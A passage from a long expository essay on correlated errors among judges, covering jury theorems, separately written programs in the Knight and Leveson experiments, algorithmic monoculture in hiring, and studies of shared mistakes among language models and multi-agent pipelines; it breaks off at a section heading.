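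Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a general version of this limit. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which its members are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are equally likely to be right or wrong. A large group can therefore do worse than one person. In one of their examples, voters are right 99 per cent of the time on easy problems and 49 per cent on difficult ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A single voter is right 74 per cent of the time, while the majority in a very large group is right only about half the time.

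A shared blind spot also changes what a commander should conclude from a vote. If errors are independent, the size of the majority is a good guide to whether it is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right as 1/(1+(q/p)^d), where p is each adviser's chance of being right, q the chance of being wrong, and d the margin of votes. The table compares this probability with the one for the five officers who share a doctrine.

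| Vote | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if one situation in ten is new |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 80% | 84% |
| 4 to 1 | 98% | 92% |
| 5 to 0 | 99.9% | 88% |

In the last column, a unanimous staff is less trustworthy than one with a single dissenter. The officers are most likely to agree in new situations, where they are nearly all wrong, so one dissenting vote means the situation is probably familiar. This reversal depends on the figure of 8 per cent, and a milder blind spot might not produce it. But any blind spot of this kind makes unanimity less reassuring than the formula implies.

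The common influence can also be a person. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews a 1989 result by Philip Boland and colleagues, who showed that a single influential source can limit a group's accuracy no matter how many people join it. If everyone follows the source, the result of the vote is the source's opinion. By Bar-Joseph's account, Israel's generals and ministers were close to this position in 1973 because they relied on what the head of military intelligence told them.

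A large group can still reach the right answer when its members' votes are correlated. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a suitable voting rule achieves this if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their votes move together, shrinks as the group grows. It can shrink when people mainly influence their neighbours, but not when every new officer attends the same staff college.

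### How many officers is a staff worth?

A common way to summarise this dependence is the effective number, the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as a given group of correlated ones. If N judges are equally accurate and each pair has the same correlation r, the effective number is

N/(1+(N−1)r).

The formula is based on how much the share of right answers varies from case to case. Adding judges makes this share steadier because independent errors partly cancel out, but correlated errors cancel less. The share for the five officers varies as much as it would for 5/(1+4×0.36), or about two, independent officers. Adding more officers raises this number towards a limit of 1/r, which is 2.8 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly conclude that when estimating a quantity, a set of dependent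 sources is worth a smaller set of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula to a panel of nine AI models with an average correlation of 0.39 and finds them equivalent to 2.18 independent models.

The effective number measures how steady the average is, but it is a poor guide to how often the majority is right. Two independent officers who settled ties by tossing a coin would be right 80 per cent of the time, the same as one officer alone. The majority of the five correlated officers is right 89 per cent of the time, about as often as the majority of three independent officers would be.

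The effective number also leaves out which situations the errors fall in. Two other staffs might again have members who are right 80 per cent of the time on average, with a correlation of 0.36. On the first staff, each officer is right 99.5 per cent of the time in 60 per cent of situations, and 50.75 per cent of the time in the rest. On the second, each is right 98.8 per cent of the time in 62 per cent of situations, and 49.3 per cent of the time in the rest. With five officers, both staffs have an effective number of about two and a majority that is right slightly more than 80 per cent of the time. But if each staff grew to 20,000 officers, the first staff's majority would be right 99 per cent of the time, and the second's only about 63 per cent. The difference comes from the harder situations, where each officer is right slightly more than half the time on the first staff and slightly less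 than half on the second.

Braha and de Aguiar credit Kaniovski with showing in 2010 that average competence and pairwise correlation are not enough to determine how often a majority is right. *Bounds on the competence of a homogeneous jury* (2012) works out the best and worst cases when the correlations are unknown, and finds that a large jury of not very competent members may do worse than a coin toss.

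The pairwise figures can guarantee a minimum probability that the majority is right. Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in 1992, and *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) restates his result. Let d be the amount by which the expected number of right votes exceeds half the group, and let σ² be the variance of the number of right votes, which grows when votes are positively correlated. The majority is then right with probability at least d²/(σ²+d²).

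For five independent officers this guarantees 74 per cent, and for the five with a correlation of 0.36 it guarantees 54 per cent. The true figures are much higher, at 94 and 89 per cent. Arrhenius and Markström explain that the bound is loose because it uses only the correlations between pairs of voters, while a full description would also need those among every larger set. The theorem still shows that positive correlation lowers the guarantee, and that negative correlation, where one officer tends to be right when another is wrong, raises it above the level for independent officers.

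### When it pays to be alike

Some attacks fail unless every unit does its part, so a correct majority is not enough. A shared frame is much better for these attacks. Suppose that five units must each read a situation before acting, and each reads it correctly 90 per cent of the time. If they share one frame completely, so that they always read the situation alike, all five are right together 90 per cent of the time. If their frames are independent, this happens only 59 per cent of the time.

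But with the shared frame, all five are also wrong together 10 per cent of the time, compared with once in 100,000 times with independent frames. If the army needs just one unit to notice that something is wrong, independent frames are far better.

Which matters more depends on the stakes. Suppose a mixed result counts as neither good nor bad. The shared frame adds 31 percentage points to the chance of joint success and 10 to the chance of disaster, in which all five units are wrong together. It is therefore the better choice if the disaster is less than about three times as bad as the success is good. A failed local attack might meet that condition, but losing an army or a war probably would not.

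So similarity helps a group act together but makes it less likely that someone will notice an error. A warning from one member helps only if the others listen, and they did not listen to General Michel in 1911 or to the sergeant in Unit 8200. If the majority overrules every warning, the group gets only the benefit of a majority vote. That benefit is still considerable for five independent units, whose majority would be right 99 per cent of the time.

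### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers face the same problem when they build software that must not fail, such as flight controls. One solution is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote on the output. In a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why the versions can fail together even if the teams never meet.

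In their model, for each input, a fraction θ of all the programmers who might write the program would write a version that fails on it. If NASA picks two programmers at random, both versions fail on that input with probability θ². The average of θ² over all inputs equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ, which measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. The versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard. The same rule applies to the five officers. Their error rate is 12 per cent in familiar situations and 92 per cent in new ones, and this variation raises the chance that any two are both wrong from 4 to 9.8 per cent.

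Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the idea with two coins that do not affect each other. In one condition each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time, and in another 60 per cent. If one condition is chosen at random for both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of the 25 per cent expected of independent coins.

The effect can be large when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee had no field data, so they assumed a distribution they considered reasonable, in which a single version fails on about two inputs in 10,000 and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of versions to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen. Five versions still reduce failures about a hundredfold, but they would reduce them more than 100,000-fold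 if failures were independent. If some inputs cause more than half of versions to fail, adding versions can eventually make the system worse.

In this model, programmers can make the same mistakes without having anything in common, because some inputs may be hard for anyone. Likewise, when several officers misread the same battle, the shared error alone cannot show that their doctrine caused it. Historians would also need to know whether officers with different training found different situations hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to let teams use deliberately different methods, so that different inputs could be hard for different teams.

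Learning from failure can also make systems more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Similarly, if an army drills every officer on the same past defeats, its officers might make fewer mistakes overall but have more of the remaining ones in common.

### A better algorithm that leaves its users worse off

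The dangers discussed so far arise in new or difficult cases. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing a method can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on the same list. Its own evaluator would have judged the remaining candidates independently, and might have spotted a good one whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

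Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this second look can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. Their theorem holds under two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use whatever its rival does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

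For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is any good, and rank them according to the Mallows model, a standard way of generating rankings with random errors. A human evaluator puts the good candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and an algorithm does so 61 per cent of the time, so each firm gains by switching to the algorithm. But between them, the firms hire the good candidate 88.4 per cent of the time with separate human evaluators and 87.7 per cent of the time when both use the algorithm.

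That loss is tiny, as are most of the losses Kleinberg and Raghavan report. In one of their examples the firms end up about 4 per cent worse off, and in another, with three firms, the loss is about 0.2 per cent. They also construct cases where the shared algorithm turns a gain into an overall loss. Other standard ranking models don't meet their conditions. In one, sharing makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better to use the same ranking as its rival. If the algorithm is accurate enough, everyone gains from sharing it anyway.

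*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the possible loss from monoculture in its model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture in that model does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves the question open for other models. Everyday losses of this size would be hard to notice, as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, but would also be a weak reason to give up a better method. The rare case in which everyone is wrong at once is still the stronger reason for concern.

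### What an enemy gains from a predictable defender

The five officers' majority is right 89 per cent of the time if chance decides which situations they meet, because new situations are then rare. If an enemy who knows their doctrine presents them only with new situations, the majority is right less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

A simple game shows how useful such knowledge is. A defender has one reserve and must place it behind either a plain or a forest. The attacker chooses where to strike without seeing the reserve. The table gives invented figures for the attacker's chance of success.

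| | Reserve behind the plain | Reserve behind the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Attack across the plain | 30% | 80% |
| Attack through the forest | 60% | 10% |

A defender who always does the same thing should guard the plain, because the attacker's best chance of success is then 60 per cent instead of 80. This doctrine is sensible, but an attacker who knows it will go through the forest and succeed 60 per cent of the time.

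The defender can do better by choosing at random, guarding the plain 70 per cent of the time and the forest 30 per cent. The attacker then succeeds 45 per cent of the time by either route, and gains nothing from knowing the percentages. An attacker who knew nothing about the defender could also guarantee a 45 per cent chance of success by tossing a coin to choose the route. Knowing the fixed rule therefore raises the attacker's chance of success by 15 percentage points.

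Generals seldom decide at random, but they can keep the reserve somewhere between the two routes. Suppose it arrives late on either route, and the attacker succeeds 50 per cent of the time on the plain and 35 per cent in the forest. Even an attacker who knows where the reserve is will succeed at most half the time. Gamelin had a reserve of this kind near Reims until he sent it to the Dutch flank.

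A stubborn general can be predictable without resembling other generals, and five garrisons can all follow the 70–30 rule yet remain unpredictable if each draws lots separately. Sameness helps the attacker when the shared rule prescribes a fixed choice, because a lesson learned at one garrison then works at the others. An attacker who has discovered that one garrison always guards the plain can expect to take three out of five garrisons if they all share the habit, but only 2.4 if the other four choose at random. The difference grows with every garrison that shares the habit, though the attacker has to discover the habit only once.

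## Controlled experiments: separately built programs and separately trained models

The example of the five officers is hypothetical, so it can't show how correlated real errors are. To measure that, we have to count how often judges who worked separately fail together. Software engineers did this in the 1980s because safety systems had begun to depend on the answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and the Swedish railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg. Engineers who predicted the reliability of such systems assumed that the programs would fail independently.

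Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a small anti-missile program from the same specification. The program had to determine from simulated radar echoes which of 15 conditions held, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference book but were told not to discuss the project with one another.

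Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

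A single program failed 702 times on average. Voting among three randomly chosen programs would have reduced that to about 37 failures, making the system about 19 times more reliable. If the programs' failures had been independent, the three would have failed only about once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases.

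The shared mistakes turned up at both universities, so a common lecturer cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification caused them, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. They thought it more likely that some parts of the problem are hard for everyone, which is the idea behind Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggested that testing may catch one-off mistakes more easily, leaving mostly shared ones.

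### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of separately written programs, and three of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, that the problem was too small to allow real diversity, and that UCLA's experiments had produced different results. Avizienis believed a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

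Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than any UCLA programs with published failure rates. More importantly, they found no sign that UCLA had tested for independence. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults in the code, but two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. UCLA's specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

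This is one side's account, and Knight and Leveson chose which criticisms to quote. A later experiment led by NASA is better evidence because people from both sides took part. Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, both co-wrote the resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Four universities produced 20 programs for the experiment, and Knight and Leveson report that these did not fail independently either. A single program failed on 0.6 per cent of cases and a group of three on 0.02 per cent.

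A better process might still reduce shared failures, as the critics argued, since nobody had compared different processes on the same problem. But an engineer could not safely assume that separately built programs fail independently on an airliner, where the usual target is no more than one critical failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify that assumption at that level of reliability.

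### The same test with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original anti-missile specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models, including several from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had every model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

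The average AI program failed 387 times, compared with 702 for the average student program, but the AI programs gained less from voting. Three AI programs voting together failed 131 times on average, compared with about 37 for three student programs.

The failures behind that average were concentrated in a minority of groups. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and 11,844 never failed. The others must have failed about 416 times each on average, so a few faults shared by many programs probably caused most of the failures. Changing the programming language made little difference. Shape of Code counts 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs and 424 among those in each of the other two languages, so almost the same inputs must have made programs fail in all three.

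Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If so, the programs failed together partly because they had the same instructions, and different training might not have helped. The problem is well known among software researchers, and the models' training text may have included discussions of it.

A broader test suggests that using different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems. Single programs passed every test for a problem 88 per cent of the time, and a vote among five programs did so 91 per cent of the time. That gain was 44 per cent of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell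 below 30 per cent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests record which wrong answer a model picks, so researchers can see whether two models make the same mistake or just fail on the same question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models this way on two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

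| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Answer options per question | 3 to 10, usually 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose among wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs of models above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

Restricting the count to shared errors matters because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

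When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing an architecture, or basic design, added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard that recorded it. Even after allowing for these links, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. So a buyer who picks the two best models from different companies may get a pair with unusually similar mistakes.

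Models from different companies can make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related.

The overlap also distorts scores when one model grades another, which is now common. A grader that shares a mistake with the model it is grading marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the grader's own company.

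In a more practical task, they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. The errors had a correlation of about 0.65 even between models from different companies. This figure is probably too high, because if the human rater undervalued a résumé, every model that rated it fairly would appear to have made the same error.

### What shared errors do to a job market

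Kim and colleagues then used these ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, firms filling the same kind of job each interviewed their top-ranked quarter of the same applicants. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people, and the other 75 per cent would get no interviews. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each of the 20 firms picked a model at random, about 20 per cent of applicants still got no interview. Some of them may have been unsuitable, since even perfect, fully independent judges would reject the same poor candidates.

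Another simulation modelled hiring rather than interviews. Each of 30 firms hired one of 60 applicants, moving down its list if its first choice went elsewhere. The applicants who found jobs did best when all the firms used one model, because the highest-ranked applicants received many offers and could choose the firm they liked most. Applying to many firms also helped less when the firms shared a model. Someone who applied to 30 firms was then about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when rankings were random.

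Among the markets that used language models, the firms did worst when they all relied on one randomly chosen model, much as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Recent models make more similar errors than a random selection does, but in this simulation their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025), a study of 50 models on six prediction tasks, also supports a moderate view. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Even rewording the prompt made a single model's predictions more varied.

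### Are the questions simply hard?

The comparison with random guessing assumes that a mistaken model is equally likely to pick any wrong answer. Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Darwin. Most people who get this wrong will say Sydney. If three quarters of the wrong answers are Sydney and the rest are split equally between Perth and Darwin, two models with nothing in common will choose the same city 59 per cent of the time when both are wrong, which is almost exactly the agreement on Helm.

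*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) bases its objection on this problem. A claim that models agree too much requires a null model, an assumption about how often independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues' null model left out how hard each question is and how tempting its wrong answers are. Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.

In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from exam design called item response theory. They treated every answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing a correct option or by rejecting a wrong one. In the Australian example, "Sydney" would be a hard item because it is hard to reject. The chance that model *j* gets item *i* right is

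Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is a standard curve that turns the result into a probability. After fitting these values, they subtracted each predicted probability from the actual outcome and checked whether the remainders were still correlated.

The models looked strongly correlated when the method accounted only for ability. Accounting for difficulty as well removed most of the correlation on Helm, where it became slightly negative for some pairs, and reduced the correlation on Hugging Face.

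Their second experiment shows how the correction can hide real similarity. If ten models from one company have all learned the same false fact, a researcher who studies only these ten will see every model fail the question and conclude that it is very hard. The null model will then predict all ten failures. If the researcher adds ten models from other companies and nine of them answer correctly, the question no longer looks very hard, and the first ten models' shared failure stands out.

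Jo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and the correlation between them appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies. The same thing happened with small programs trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty programs of one type looked independent until the researchers added programs of other types.

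The Helm result therefore has two possible explanations. Its models may make mistakes independently once difficulty is taken into account, or they may all be so alike that their shared mistakes look like the effect of difficulty. Jo and colleagues cannot tell which is true. In Hugging Face's more varied collection of models, they found two clusters that seemed to follow the models' makers and families rather than the subjects the models were good at. They conclude that some monoculture exists on that leaderboard.

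A more elaborate null model would not solve the problem. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise researchers to decide beforehand what kinds of agreement count as normal, and to check whether the result holds under several reasonable choices.

Whether to account for the difficulty of the cases depends on the question. A hospital that runs two models as a safeguard needs to know how often both fail, whatever the reason. Knight and Leveson took the same view of their programs in operation. If the hospital is considering replacing one of the models, it needs to know whether a replacement would fail on different cases, and then difficulty matters a great deal.

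A question may also be hard for every model because the text they all learned from repeats the same mistake, and not just because of the question itself. Similarly, a historian who studied only French generals might conclude that no one could have foreseen the Ardennes attack.

### Similar answers and similar failures

Models also give similar answers when no answer is wrong. Liwei Jiang and colleagues studied this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using a collection of 26,000 open-ended requests that Finisky's *The Hivemind of Language Models* describes. One request was for a metaphor about time. According to the blog post *NeurIPS 2025 Proved It*, 25 models gave 50 answers each, and all 1,250 used one of two metaphors, time as a river or time as a weaver.

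People also call time a river, so the models' answers should be compared with people's. Kim and colleagues cite such a comparison by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. But neither finding is about errors, and two models could write similar poems and still make different mistakes in arithmetic.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether similarity in models' open-ended answers predicts shared failures on other tasks. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, about 190,000 answers in all. They then compared the models by measuring how far apart the answers were in meaning and by using file compression, which shortens a text by exploiting its repeated patterns.

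If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves space. Where C is the compressed length, x and y are the two texts and xy is one followed by the other, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Suppose one answer compresses to 600 bytes and another to 500. If the two compress together to 650 bytes, the distance is 0.25 and they share many patterns. If they compress to 1,000 bytes, the distance is 0.83 and they share few. Texts can score as similar just because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled each answer's bytes at random, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances did not predict.

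They then gave the same models ten sets of test questions, asking each question five times. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the times when at least one was wrong. They subtracted the agreement expected by chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. This deals with the Sydney problem but works less well for questions that are hard for every model. Those questions should raise the figure for all pairs, so they matter less when comparing pairs.

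Models whose answers had different patterns shared fewer failures. The partial rank correlation between difference in pattern and shared failure was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten tests, though clearly so on only four. The average score for shared failure, where 0 is chance and 1 the maximum, fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns to 0.086 among those with the most different. Difference in meaning hardly mattered, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes, so two models that seem to disagree in conversation may still fail on the same test questions.

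A correlation of −0.216 is weak, and it depends on how the data are processed. Without the shuffling step, the correlation with compression distance was slightly positive. Before allowing for meaning, Tieman and Markou found a correlation of about −0.14 when they corrected for accuracy by ranking the models, but only −0.03 with a simpler correction. They did not test whether a group of models chosen using this measure makes better decisions. The measure might help a buyer compare candidates, but it isn't proof that two models are independent.

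### What makes models err alike

Common training text is an obvious possible cause of shared errors, since developers all draw heavily on the public internet. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a study that asked models from four families about the features of 300 writing systems. Their answers departed from the expected frequencies in almost the same directions and by similar amounts. The paper attributes this to the web text that all four learned from, because the companies and their training methods differ in most other ways. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlated errors in AI forecasts, lists two other possible causes: similar architecture and similar preference training, which rewards answers that people like.

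Some evidence suggests that training after pretraining makes a single model more likely to repeat its mistakes. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports an experiment that took questions a model had answered confidently but wrongly and asked each one ten more times. In 68 per cent of cases the model kept inventing the same false name or thing. Before that training, disagreement among a model's repeated answers was a fairly good sign that it was wrong, but afterwards it was little better than chance. This is a good reason not to treat a model's repeated answers as independent, but it doesn't show that preference training makes different companies' models invent the same thing.

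The best-supported cause of shared mistakes is that some tasks are hard, or have a tempting wrong answer, for almost anyone. The students in the 1986 experiment had no pretraining in common and still made the same mistakes. This may also help explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Once a model has learned the easy questions, those with tempting wrong answers account for a larger share of its remaining errors. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that give the right answer would both be marked wrong.

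Some apparent structure in model errors comes from the tests themselves. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions needed the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from models preferring certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. After Ali removed this effect, the marginal pattern that remained seemed to come from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

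To isolate the effect of training text, researchers would have to pretrain several models that differ only in that text and compare their mistakes. None of these studies did this. Kim and colleagues, like Tieman and Markou, used existing models, which differ in many ways at once. Kim and colleagues' figures for company and architecture are therefore associations. Two models from one company may share text, engineers, preference data or an ancestor model, and the figures don't separate the effects of these.

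### How far the tests reach current models

The newest models in Kim and colleagues' study date from 2024, and Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards. Models have since improved so much that the exact percentages in these studies are probably out of date. Tieman and Markou included models as recent as GPT-5.6, and even their most dissimilar pairs shared wrong answers more often than chance. The coding agents that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. So the correlation did not disappear as models improved, but it is unclear whether it has grown, because no study here measured old and new models in the same way.

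*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (November 2026) evaluates language models' estimates as a starting point for statistical analysis of small datasets. In a small comparison of 34 estimates, the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini 3 models had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. These figures can mislead, because part of the correlation seems to come from all three models estimating how a factor relates to the outcome by itself, when the analysis needed its effect with the other factors held constant. Correcting for this lowered the correlations on the real datasets, where the factors are related to one another, but the correlations persisted in a randomised test.

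## Experiments with groups: AI agents, and officers beside language models

Companies increasingly use several AI agents for one task, often all built on the same base model. In the experiments described so far, each model worked alone and researchers compared the answers afterwards. Agents that work together can pool what they know and correct one another, so a group might do better than the overlap in its members' errors suggests. It might also do worse if the agents argue one another out of right answers or each leave the checking to the others.

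### Ten traders with one model

In a prediction market, traders buy shares in the answer they think is right, the price rises as more of them buy, and the final price serves as the group's estimate. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran such a market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Each copy started with $100 and bought shares in an answer whenever its confidence in that answer was higher than the current price. The copies traded on 50 questions in a row and kept their winnings, so those that were right early had more to bet later.

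The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten-agent market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, and a single copy alone was right 70.2 per cent. That difference is well within the margin of error, and other runs of the same market scored 68.0 and 70.4 per cent. The market probably did no harm, but the nine extra copies did not improve accuracy. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better.

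Begin and colleagues also compared four small models from different developers. Two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Two different models had a correlation of 0.40, so using different models removed less than half of the correlation. Some of the rest probably comes from the questions, which were from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where one wrong answer tempts almost everyone.

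Begin and colleagues compared saved versions of the same model from before and after preference training to find out where the correlation among copies comes from. The training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an openly documented model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Another pair showed a larger rise, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier model in that pair was hardly better than guessing, and guesses don't correlate with each other.

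This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model fail together more often. It is weaker evidence that such training makes different companies' models alike, because Begin and colleagues did not compare different models before and after it. Suppose a model picks the wrong answer to some question 60 per cent of the time before training and 95 per cent of the time after. Two copies will now nearly always be wrong together on that question, but the model's answers may be no more similar to those of other companies' models. Making the copies' word choice more random lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and reduced accuracy by only two points. Much of the correlation among copies therefore seems to come from the copies simply repeating the same answer.

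Preference training can still be worthwhile. The larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 68 to 78 per cent over the same step, so someone using one copy got much more accurate answers, even though adding a second copy had become less useful.

### A second agent as a safeguard

Many companies have one AI agent check or continue another's work. An engineer who treats the second agent as a backup may multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail, as engineers did in the 1980s with separately written programs. This calculation assumes that the agents fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested that assumption in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, using 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. They registered their hypotheses in advance and scored every mission with fixed rules, so that an AI judge could not introduce further correlations.

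When both agents were copies of mistral-small-24b, they both failed on 90 per cent of the missions on which at least one failed. If each agent failed on 10 per cent of missions, for example, both would fail on about 9.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their failures were independent.

Replacing the second agent with a different model weakened the link significantly, and did so again in two other arrangements of agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues had expected a further improvement when the different model came from a different company, but found none. This fits fairly well with the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues, where whether models came from the same company made only a small difference.

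The second agent starts from whatever the first hands over, so some of the failures behind the 90 per cent figure may come from inherited mistakes rather than shared blind spots. But a different model would inherit the same mistakes, so the drop after a change of model is better evidence of shared blind spots than the 90 per cent figure.

The figure also depends on how often each agent fails. If one agent fails on 10 per cent of missions and the other on 30 per cent, both can fail on at most a third of the missions on which either does, however alike they are. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that such measures can reverse the ranking of two conditions. Their other main measure, the odds ratio, avoids this problem. The odds that the second copy failed were about 780 times higher when the first had failed than when it had not.

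Using a different model only partly protects against shared failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an experiment in which McDonnell and others tested three agents with quite different learning methods, none of them a language model. The agents still failed together about 3.5 times as often as independent ones would have.

### Panels that agree on the wrong diagnosis

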